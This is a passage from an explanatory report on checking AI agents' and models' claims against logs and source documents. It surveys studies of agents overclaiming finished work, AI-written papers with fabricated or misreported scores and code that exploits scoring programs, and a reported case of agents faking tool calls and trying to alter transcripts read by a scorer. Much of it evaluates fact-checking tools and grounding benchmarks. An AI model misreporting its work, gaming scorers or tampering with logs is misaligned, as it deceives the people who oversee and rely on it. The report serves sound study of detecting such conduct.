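Of 33 production agents that the coding agents had extended with new features, 13 also reported results that their own logs or files contradicted. One, which updates documentation, declared its work complete even though four of the five required sections were empty in every test.

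A report can also match the coding agent's records but give readers a poor idea of the result. Eleven attempts to build a new agent ended with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases, but the finished agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. A report that such an agent passed its practice cases would be grounded without showing that the agent works.

### Automatic checks of work reports

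An LLM judge can read the report and the log together, but its accuracy varies greatly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims that their rules could not match to an action. On a sample of 99 such claims, the model found support for 67 percent and a human coder for 36 percent. The two agreed on 56 percent. Because the model was too lenient, the researchers treat the 35.3 percent in the earlier table as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

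Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It is instructed to check reported observations, which version or object the evidence applies to, how much success is claimed, and technical explanations. The comparison method used the same model with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Precision on unfaithful claims (%) | Recall on unfaithful claims (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
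|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9 | 87.0 | 93.1 |
| Plain request | 78.8 | 59.7 | 80.4 |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. In one case, a report said a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the plain request missed. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict, as when it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it existed.

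The same team wrote the instructions and labeled the claims, and acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors. The two studies also can't show how much of the difference comes from the model, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested only the claims that their rules could not settle, which were probably harder.

### Research written by AI

Some AI agents carry out whole research projects, from running experiments to writing the paper. The sources for such a paper include its code, logs and result files. An auditor who reads only the paper has little chance of finding a hidden flaw. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which auditors were right 53.7 percent of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with the records of the work. The test set was balanced, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

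The records help because many false results conflict with them. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites FabScore, an audit of 144 AI-written papers that classified 21.2 percent of the claims as fabricated. AI reviewers had missed 86.2 percent of the fabricated claims. However, 85.9 percent of the fabricated results contradicted existing logs, so a checker could often find the error without repeating the experiment.

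An integrity audit in *FARS* (2026) flagged problems in 39 of 140 papers written by an automated research system.

#### ScientistOne's four checks

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers from five automated research systems, including their own. The tasks were computing problems with a program that scores each solution. The audit has four parts:

1. **Score verification** runs the submitted code again and compares the result with the score in the paper. It allows a difference of at least 1 percent, or more if the score varies between runs.
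2. **Specification violation** looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program. Several runs of an LLM judge vote on the verdict.
3. **Reference verification** searches academic databases for each cited work.
4. **Method-code alignment** asks whether the paper describes the algorithm that the code uses, again by a vote of LLM judges. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

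The table shows the results of the three checks on the system's own work. One task's scores depended on the hardware, so score verification covers 12 papers per system.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule violations | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
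| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Some failures were clear misreporting. AI-Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 in one paper, but the submitted code had scored 22.79 and the higher number came from a different experiment. Other failures had more innocent causes. For example, some AutoResearchClaw programs could not be rerun because helper files were missing. The researchers also attribute most of AI-Scientist v2's rule violations to the system being poorly suited to the tasks. The one ScientistOne paper that did not match its code described "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code never called an LLM.

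ScientistOne also cites a log line for each number as it writes. A program matched 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1 percent) to the cited line. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as "80GB GPU", which describes hardware, not a result. The rate is high partly because the system corrects or removes unsupported claims before it releases a paper. The check also allows a 5 percent difference, so it would accept a reported 87 where the log has 84. Like VERITYGATE's number test, it could also match a figure to a log line that records a different measurement.

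#### False results that agree with the log

Tracing numbers to a log can't detect an error that is also in the log. Dong (2026) tested this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, using small scientific programs and written reports of their results. In 49 faulty cases, the report, the results file and the log disagreed with one another or with the program's run. In another 25, Dong put the same wrong number in all three.

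A rule-based check caught all 49 inconsistent cases but missed all 25 consistent ones. An LLM auditor, which could also read the code, flagged 23 of those 25. In one case, it worked out that the answer should be 1, not the reported 1,000. Its reasons were sound in 21 of the 23 cases and relied on wrong calculations in the other two. The auditor also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be correct, although eight of those objections identified real defects in the test material.

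The LLM auditor was less reliable at judging whether the scientific code itself was correct. Dong tested it on 81 defective and 150 correct programs, each meant to perform one step of a larger research problem. Programs were classed as correct or defective by whether they passed tests written by scientists, which the auditor could not see. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if the model found a serious problem in any reading.

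| Task description | Readings | Defective programs flagged (%) | Correct programs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 8 | 87.7 | 68.7 |
| The one step the code should perform | 8 | 72.8 | 36.0 |
| The one step the code should perform | 1 | 61.7 | 19.8 |

When the auditor was given the whole problem as the task, it sometimes rejected correct code for a single step because the code didn't solve the whole problem. Telling the auditor which step the code was meant to solve roughly halved the false alarms. More readings found more defects but also produced more false alarms, and balanced accuracy was slightly lower with eight readings (68 percent) than with one (71 percent). Some of the auditor's apparent errors may come from flaws in the test collection, where a separate audit found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct answers.

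The VeriLoop system combines both kinds of check. In a test on 16 research projects, seven of them defective, its rules blocked five of the defective projects and two sound ones. An LLM auditor identified all 16 correctly. The rules missed an error in a formula and a conclusion that went beyond the results, which a search for numbers would not reveal. One false alarm occurred because a report gave a change as "1.4598 percentage points below", while the log had −1.4598. The rules take almost no compute, so their warnings could go to the LLM auditor instead of blocking a project.

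### What a log cannot settle

#### Missing records

A missing log entry contradicts an agent's claim only if the log is complete, and records of agents' work often have gaps. In the study that produced FaithDetector, 56 of 395 disputed claims remained unresolved because the records did not show what state the work was in.

Some audits combine missing evidence with confirmed errors, which can make a system look less truthful than it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, define an "audit claim drift rate" for research systems:

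rate = (confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked

InternAgent-1.5 had a combined rate of 100 percent for mismatched and unverifiable claims about how it had implemented a memory design, but all 16 claims were unverifiable and none was a confirmed mismatch. Across all the comparisons, the three rival systems had 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 unverifiable claims in 344 judgments. The researchers' own system, Xcientist, had 3 confirmed mismatches and 26 unverifiable claims in 362 judgments. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from better records, and the combined rate does not measure how many claims are false.

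#### Mistake or deception?

A log can show that a report is false, but not why the agent wrote it. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent. The agent had evidence in its context that it had skipped files, but it may not have used that evidence when it wrote the report.

The study suggests two ways that training could produce false reports of finished work. Graders may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing claim of it, so the model learns to make the claim. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them and never had to learn the difference between finishing and reporting that it had finished. The study does not test either explanation, and neither requires the model to intend to deceive.

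Which remedy is likely to work depends on the cause. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

Tampering with the log is stronger evidence of deception than a false report, because the agent must take a separate step to hide what it did. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts had tried ways to alter them. An operator who relies on a log should therefore store it where the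 agent cannot change it, and have it recorded by the software that executes each command rather than by the agent.

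## How accurate are the checkers?

Researchers test a checker on claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported, and count how often its verdicts match the labels. The score depends on which claims they choose, how they combine the two kinds of error (passing unsupported claims and flagging supported ones), and whether the labels are right. If unsupported claims are rare, most of the claims flagged by even a high-scoring checker may be supported.

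### What LLM-AggreFact contains

MiniCheck's developers assembled LLM-AggreFact, a standard public test for checkers. Each item consists of one or more documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support the claim, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The items come from 11 earlier data sets. The table shows how many items in the test set come from each, as reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a report on a commercial checker.

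| Data set | Origin of the claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and business descriptions by LLMs | 15,102 | 1,269 |
| ExpertQA | LLM answers to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 |
| LFQA | Long LLM answers | 1,121 | 790 |
| REVEAL | Steps in LLMs' reasoning | 400 | 1,310 |
| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT answers | 376 | 1,190 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 789 | 299 |
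| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries by older models | 501 | 57 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries by older models | 285 | 273 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences by people | 111 | 247 |

The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy because plain accuracy would be misleading. A program that accepted every claim would be right on 92 percent of RAGTruth but would catch none of the unsupported claims. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50 percent.

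The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each data set and then takes the plain average of the 11 results, so that RAGTruth, which has more than half the claims, doesn't dominate. The averaging method can change the score considerably. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that one model's verdicts scored 73.3 percent when averaged over data sets and 79.3 percent when all the claims were pooled.

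Other studies use macro F1, which also gives the two labels equal weight but depends on the share of claims that are unsupported. Suppose a checker flags 80 percent of unsupported claims and 10 percent of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85 percent whatever that share is. Its macro F1 is 85 percent if half the claims are unsupported, but 69 percent if only one in 20 is. Macro F1 scores from collections with different shares of unsupported claims are therefore not comparable.

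### The best results in late 2026

The table shows the six highest averages that Hobbs and Hinson report, including their own system's. They took the other scores from the public leaderboard on November 15, 2026. All figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Checker | Average of 11 sets | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 90.6 |
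| Nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 | 91.6 |

All of these except GauntletScore are "decision models", a type that companies began to release in 2026. A decision model answers a closed question with a probability and writes no text. GauntletScore asks two decision models questions about each part of a claim and, in about four cases out of five, also asks a general LLM. It counts a contradiction only if two of these models agree.

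The order of these six means little. GauntletScore's average has a 95 percent confidence interval of 78.5 to 80.5, which includes the other five averages. Its lead on AggreFact-CNN rests on only 57 unsupported claims, of which it caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published its verdict on every claim, so others can recompute the score. The test labels are public, and any of these models may have been trained on them.

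General-purpose LLMs perform at about the same level. GauntletScore uses an LLM that its report doesn't name. On a sample of 2,992 claims, that LLM scored 79.6 percent alone, and the full system scored 80.0 percent.

The best score on this test has risen by only about two points since 2024, when a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters averaged 77.4 percent. All six systems score close to 60 percent on ExpertQA, not far above guessing. Such similar scores from different models could mean that the claims are very hard to check, or that many of the labels are wrong or debatable.

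### Equal scores, different errors

Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The two checkers had almost equal balanced accuracy, 73.3 percent for Jev and 73.8 percent for Astra. But they disagreed on 15 percent of the claims, and Jev accepted 23.2 percent of the unsupported ones, compared with 14.1 percent for Astra. Astra is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to keep unsupported claims out of a report, though it costs $8.93 per thousand claims, compared with about 5 cents for Jev.

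Jev's score here is also more than five points below its score on the leaderboard. This study used its own instructions and a small sample from a different part of the collection, so its results are useful for comparing the two models with each other but not with the leaders in the table.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five older checkers: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models. They used 14 data sets, counting RAGTruth's four parts separately. On five of these, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either GPT-4 Turbo or the largest MiniCheck model were flagged by both, although the two had similar overall scores. A developer studying a system's errors would therefore see quite different examples depending on the checker.

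#### Wrong estimates of error rates

Developers often use a checker to estimate how many unsupported claims a writing system produces. The table compares these estimates with human labels for one system that summarized interviews.

| Source of the estimate | Balanced accuracy on this data set (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Summaries with an unsupported claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 19.2 | 49.0 |
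| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5 | 6.3 | 19.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 72.1 | 15.7 | 40.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8 | 31.4 | 78.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one estimates the error rate at a third of its true value and the other at more than one and a half times its true value. The gap is even wider for whole summaries, because a single flag is enough to count a summary as faulty. A given checker also doesn't always err in the same direction. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the errors of all six systems that summarized interviews, but overestimated those of several that summarized meetings.

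These errors also affect comparisons between systems. On the eight data sets with texts from at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26 percent of the pairs of systems and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20 percent. Each time, the checker either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels did show. No checker rated a system significantly better when the labels showed it to be significantly worse. A large measured gap is therefore better evidence of a real difference than a small one, though it may still be false.

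The checkers also relied heavily on shared wording. They often rejected supported claims that paraphrased the source, and they often accepted unsupported claims that copied most of their words from it. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. A system that writes in its own words could therefore look less grounded than one that copies the source.

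### Errors and ambiguity in the labels

All of these scores depend on the human labels being correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked those labels on examples from 14 benchmarks: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need several steps of inference) and CoverBench (complex material such as tables).

They first had an LLM remove statements that nobody could verify alone, such as one that gives the star rating of "it" without naming the thing rated. This step removed about 42 percent of the statements. After removing near-copies of the source and balancing the labels, they had 1,749 examples. Reviewing each one by hand takes about four minutes, so they used models to choose which to review:

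1. Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40 percent of cases.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the explanations behind those disagreements in three separate roles, for completeness, logical coherence and sound reasoning. An example went forward only if an explanation passed all three, which left 344.
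3. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 344. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of the examples. After a second round to correct their own mistakes, they classified 117 examples as mislabeled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as errors by the model. The mislabeled and ambiguous examples made up about 16 percent of the 1,749 examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

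The 159 ambiguous cases fall into four main types, with 2.5 percent left over.

| Type of ambiguity | Share (%) | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7 | An article about a fashion photographer called Richardson | *Terry* Richardson is a famous photographer |
| Linguistic: the wording has several meanings | 29.6 | A betting company says of its tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologizes |
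| Knowledge: the reader needs an outside fact | 20.1 | A table of sounds in the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language uses the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1 | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Most readers would probably accept a rounded figure such as "around 198", but a benchmark's instructions may not specify whether rounding is allowed. Benchmarks can therefore label the same kind of claim differently, and a checker cannot match all of their labels.

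#### How the corrections changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabeled examples, removed the ambiguous ones and ranked nine checkers again. The table shows the top six by macro F1. "R1" marks open models trained to reason at length.

| Checker | Before (%) | Rank before | After (%) | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
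| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

Every checker's score rose by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck's rose the least, and it fell from second place to fifth. With about 1,600 examples left, differences of a point or less could be due to chance, so MiniCheck is roughly tied with its neighbors in the new ranking. Its four-point gap behind o1 is less likely to be due to chance.

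MiniCheck did worst on claims that need several steps of inference. On CoverBench, it scored more than 15 points below o1, which had examples in its prompt. The researchers trained a model of similar size on ordinary entailment data plus 25,200 artificial claims that need several steps of inference. That model's overall macro F1 was 83.8 percent, compared with 81.1 percent when it was trained without the artificial claims.

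#### Bias from letting models choose the cases

This procedure favors checkers that resemble the four LLMs that selected the cases. The reviewers saw a label only if one of those LLMs disagreed with it, so every correction moved a label toward an LLM's verdict. If all four LLMs agreed with a wrong label, the label stayed, and MiniCheck would have been marked wrong for judging that case correctly.

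Seo and colleagues left the four LLMs out of the ranking to avoid bias, but other LLMs may make similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when Jev, a model with a different design, was confident but wrong, LLM judges nearly always made the same mistake. This happened about twice as often as it would have if the errors were independent, so a panel of four LLMs probably misses many of the same cases.

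The scores on the ambiguous cases show the effect: against the original labels, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 percent, far below guessing, while MiniCheck had 30.9 percent. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases inconsistently. But these cases entered the set only because an LLM had disagreed with the label, so any model that reasons like the four LLMs was bound to score badly.

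The reviewers may also have leaned toward the models' verdicts. Before deciding, they read a model's explanation, and they saw only explanations that another model had rated convincing. Their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. Many of the changes reduced the number of claims labeled unsupported. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, that number fell from 47 to 21, while supported claims rose from 47 to 62. The original annotators may have been too strict, or the reviewers may have accepted too many plausible explanations.

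The evidence that the benchmarks contain many bad labels is fairly strong, because two people agreed on each of the 117 corrections. The new ranking is less certain, because the selection may have missed errors in the other 1,405 examples. Blind labels for a random sample of those examples would show how many it missed. The same concern applies to any study that reviews only disagreements. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, lists as a limitation that people reviewed 183 items chosen because judges disagreed on them.

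#### The gain from examples in the prompt

Seo and colleagues also tested 12 LLMs with nine worked examples in the prompt, and 11 of them improved. Macro F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 percent for o1, the best result in the study, and from 83.3 to 87.3 percent for GPT-4o. In a further test on four models, other sets of nine examples gave similar results.

The examples may not explain all of the improvement, because the two prompts also had different instructions. The prompt without examples told the model to accept a claim that the document "strongly implied", while the prompt with examples told it to reject a claim if any information was missing. A fair test of the examples would use the same instructions in both prompts.

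### FaithBench and FaithJudge

FaithBench takes the opposite approach and keeps the debatable cases. Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had divided five automatic checkers, on the reasoning that people's time is best spent on cases that programs can't settle. The collection has 660 summaries, written by ten LLMs from 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful parts with one of three labels:

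- *Unwanted*: a clear error.
- *Benign*: an addition that the passage doesn't contain, but that a reader would accept because of common knowledge or reasoning.
- *Questionable*: a case where the answer may depend on whom one asks.

A summary without any of these counts as consistent. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones. When they worked independently in the first round, it was sometimes as low as 0, so even specialists missed errors or applied different standards before comparing their judgments.

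Automatic checkers performed little better than guessing on this collection. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7 percent. The collection leaves out the easy cases, so these scores don't show that checkers are nearly useless on ordinary text. The checkers whose disagreements were used to choose the cases were certain to make many errors on them, because when two checkers disagree about a summary, one must be wrong. But MiniCheck models, which weren't used to choose the cases, scored only 50 to 55 percent, so the cases seem to be hard for checkers in general.

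#### Showing the judge other people's corrections

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, which relies on FaithBench having ten summaries of each passage. To check one summary, an LLM judge receives the passage and the other nine summaries, along with the errors that people marked in those nine, the matching parts of the passage and the labels. The judge decides whether the remaining summary is consistent with the passage.

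| Method on FaithBench | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| o3-mini without annotated summaries, best prompt | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small trained checker | 66.7 | 63.7 |

The large gain for o3-mini suggests that human annotations of the same source are very useful to a judge. With o3-mini, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. It tends to miss errors, though it missed fewer when given more annotated summaries.

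The table leaves out benign and questionable summaries. When these count as errors too, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy falls to 77.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for o3-mini with a standard prompt. On three tasks from RAGTruth, FaithJudge was 4 to 10 points better than that prompt.

FaithJudge works only for sources that already have annotated summaries, so it suits a benchmark in which new models summarize the same documents, but not a company that summarizes new documents every day. Different models may also make the same mistake on the same passage, especially since some of the passages were written to mislead them. In that case, part of FaithJudge's advantage could come from recognizing known errors, which wouldn't help it catch new kinds of error.

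### When most flags are false alarms

Many of these tests contain far more unsupported claims than an ordinary report does. Suppose a batch of texts contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. A checker flags 80 percent of the unsupported claims (its catch rate) and 10 percent of the supported ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
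| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the checker's 135 flags (30 percent) are right, even though its balanced accuracy of 85 percent is better than any average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. Supported claims are so common that the 10 percent it wrongly flags outnumber the 80 percent of unsupported claims it catches. GauntletScore, at its average rates across the 11 data sets, would do worse, raising about 211 flags, of which 39 (18 percent) would be right.

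The flags may still be useful, because reading 135 claims to find 40 of the 50 errors is much less work than reading all 1,000. But the share of flagged claims is a poor estimate of the error rate. The checker flags 13.5 percent of the claims, while only 5 percent are wrong.

#### Correcting the measured rate

If the checker's two rates are known, simple algebra can recover the true rate. The flags consist of caught errors and false alarms:

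measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the example, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5 percent.

The first equation also helps explain why one checker can overestimate the rate of unsupported claims for some systems and underestimate it for others. With these rates, the measured figure is too high when fewer than a third of the claims are unsupported and too low when more than a third are. Measured differences between systems are also smaller than the true differences, so a real difference is easier to miss. For example, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7 points.

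The correction assumes that the catch rate and the false alarm rate are the same for the new texts as for the texts used to measure them. When unsupported claims are rare, small errors in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the false alarm rate is really 12 percent, the corrected figure should be 2.2 percent instead of 5, and if it is 8 percent, the figure should be 7.6. A false alarm rate of 14 percent would give a negative result, which is a clear sign that the assumption has failed.

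Godbole and Jia tested this correction on RAGTruth. They measured MiniCheck-7B's rates on texts from one writing system and applied them to five others. The correction reduced the average error in the estimated rate on one of the four parts of the data set, from 14.4 to 7.2 points, but increased it on the other three, in one case from 3.9 to 15.3 points. The results were worst when they calibrated on the most accurate writing system, because it produced too few unsupported claims to measure the catch rate well.

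It worked better to adjust the checker's threshold so that the share of flagged claims matched the human-labeled rate on the calibration texts. This reduced the average error on all four parts, to between 1.9 and 6.0 points. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates less accurate than they were with no adjustment. The right threshold therefore depends on whether an operator wants to find individual errors or estimate how common they are.

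### Testing a checker on one's own data

Error rates vary so much between data sets that Godbole and Jia advise users to compare a checker's verdicts with human labels on their own kind of text before relying on it. The following procedure is one way to do that.

**The sample should be random** and include every writing system the operator wants to compare, not only the best one. If unsupported claims are rare, reviewers can label more of the flagged claims, as long as they also label a random sample of the others. Suppose that in the batch of 1,000, they label all 135 flagged claims and find 40 unsupported, then label 200 of the other 865 and find 2. That rate implies about 9 unsupported claims among the 865, for an estimated total of 49, or 4.9 percent. This estimate doesn't depend on error rates measured elsewhere, but it is still rough, because finding 2 in 200 is consistent with anything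 from 2 to almost 30 among the 865.

Two people should label each claim without seeing the checker's verdict, its explanation or each other's labels. They need written rules on rounding, common knowledge and likely inferences, and a short trial will show where those rules are unclear. A third person can settle disagreements. Cases that remain debatable should have their own label, because forcing them into "supported" or "unsupported" makes the checker's score depend on an arbitrary choice.

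An operator who adjusts the threshold or the prompt should measure the result on claims that weren't used for the adjustment. Do Rosario and Atef tested a combination of Jev and Astra that scored 75.8 percent when they chose its threshold using the test claims, but 74.1 percent when they chose it using other claims.

**Checkers are easier to judge when both error rates are reported for each type of claim.** GauntletScore caught 93 percent of the unsupported claims in WiCE but 58 percent of those in AggreFact-CNN, and an average would hide this difference. An operator might group claims into numbers, names, causes and comparisons, with separate figures for close paraphrases and for claims whose evidence is spread across a long source. Each type needs enough unsupported examples to estimate the catch rate well. If a checker catches 8 of 10 unsupported claims about causes, its true catch rate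 could be from about 44 to 97 percent. If it catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 66 and 90 percent.

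## How often do current models go beyond their sources?

Published rates for recent models run from about 3 percent to more than 60 percent, depending on the test. Some tests count whole answers and others count single claims, and their sources vary widely in difficulty. Most of the scores are for models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the stronger models released since then may do better.

### FACTS Grounding

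Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024 to test whether models can write long answers based on a document without adding information that isn't in it. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 1,719 tasks, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each task combines a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law.

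An answer has to pass two tests, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe:

1. **It must address the request.** If a user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3" is grounded but fails.
2. **It must be fully grounded.** The document or the request must support every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

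LLM judges apply both tests, and the grounding score is the average of the judges' scores. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 in December 2025. It has the same tasks but replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and uses a slightly modified prompt.

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human labels on 320 answers, 68 of them ungrounded. Their figures imply that the old judges caught between 10 and 20 of the 68, while the two new ones caught 33 and 46. But the new judges also rejected 42 and 69 of the 252 grounded answers. On average, the old judges accepted 86 percent of the 320 answers and the new ones 70 percent, while people accepted 79 percent. A model's score can therefore fall under version 2 without the model getting worse. Even a perfectly grounded model would score only about 78 percent if the new judges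 wrongly rejected its answers at the same rate.

The table shows version 2 scores from December 2025.

| Model | Answers that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the second, third and fourth models are roughly tied. The top four all come from Google and OpenAI, which also made the judges. LLM judges tend to favor their own output, and using two judges reduces this bias without removing it. A newer score is available only secondhand, from a March 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko. It put GPT-5.2 first, with 76.2 percent, on the public leaderboard run by the data science platform Kaggle.

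### Vectara's summary leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for RAG systems, measures how often models add to or distort an article when they summarize it. It instructs each model to use only the article, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary to at most 20 percent of the original length. Vectara's own trained checker, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and Vectara publishes the share of each model's summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count towards its rate. Vectara reports the share of articles each model summarized as a separate "answer rate".

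The original test used about 1,000 articles, and the best models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart. An August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, lists a hallucination rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as part of a reference manual for a processor.

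Rates on the new articles were much higher. Among models that answered at least 95 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Longer and more complex articles led to higher rates. Such articles may be harder for the checker as well as for the models, so false alarms could account for some of the increase.

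The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

### HalluHard

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test give the model the right document. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models that had to supply their own sources. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another LLM asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The prompts require citations for factual claims.

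For the first three subjects, a program extracts claims from each answer and samples up to five. An LLM judge searches for the cited work and retrieves its full text, including PDF files. It then asks whether the work exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims that could be extracted and verified

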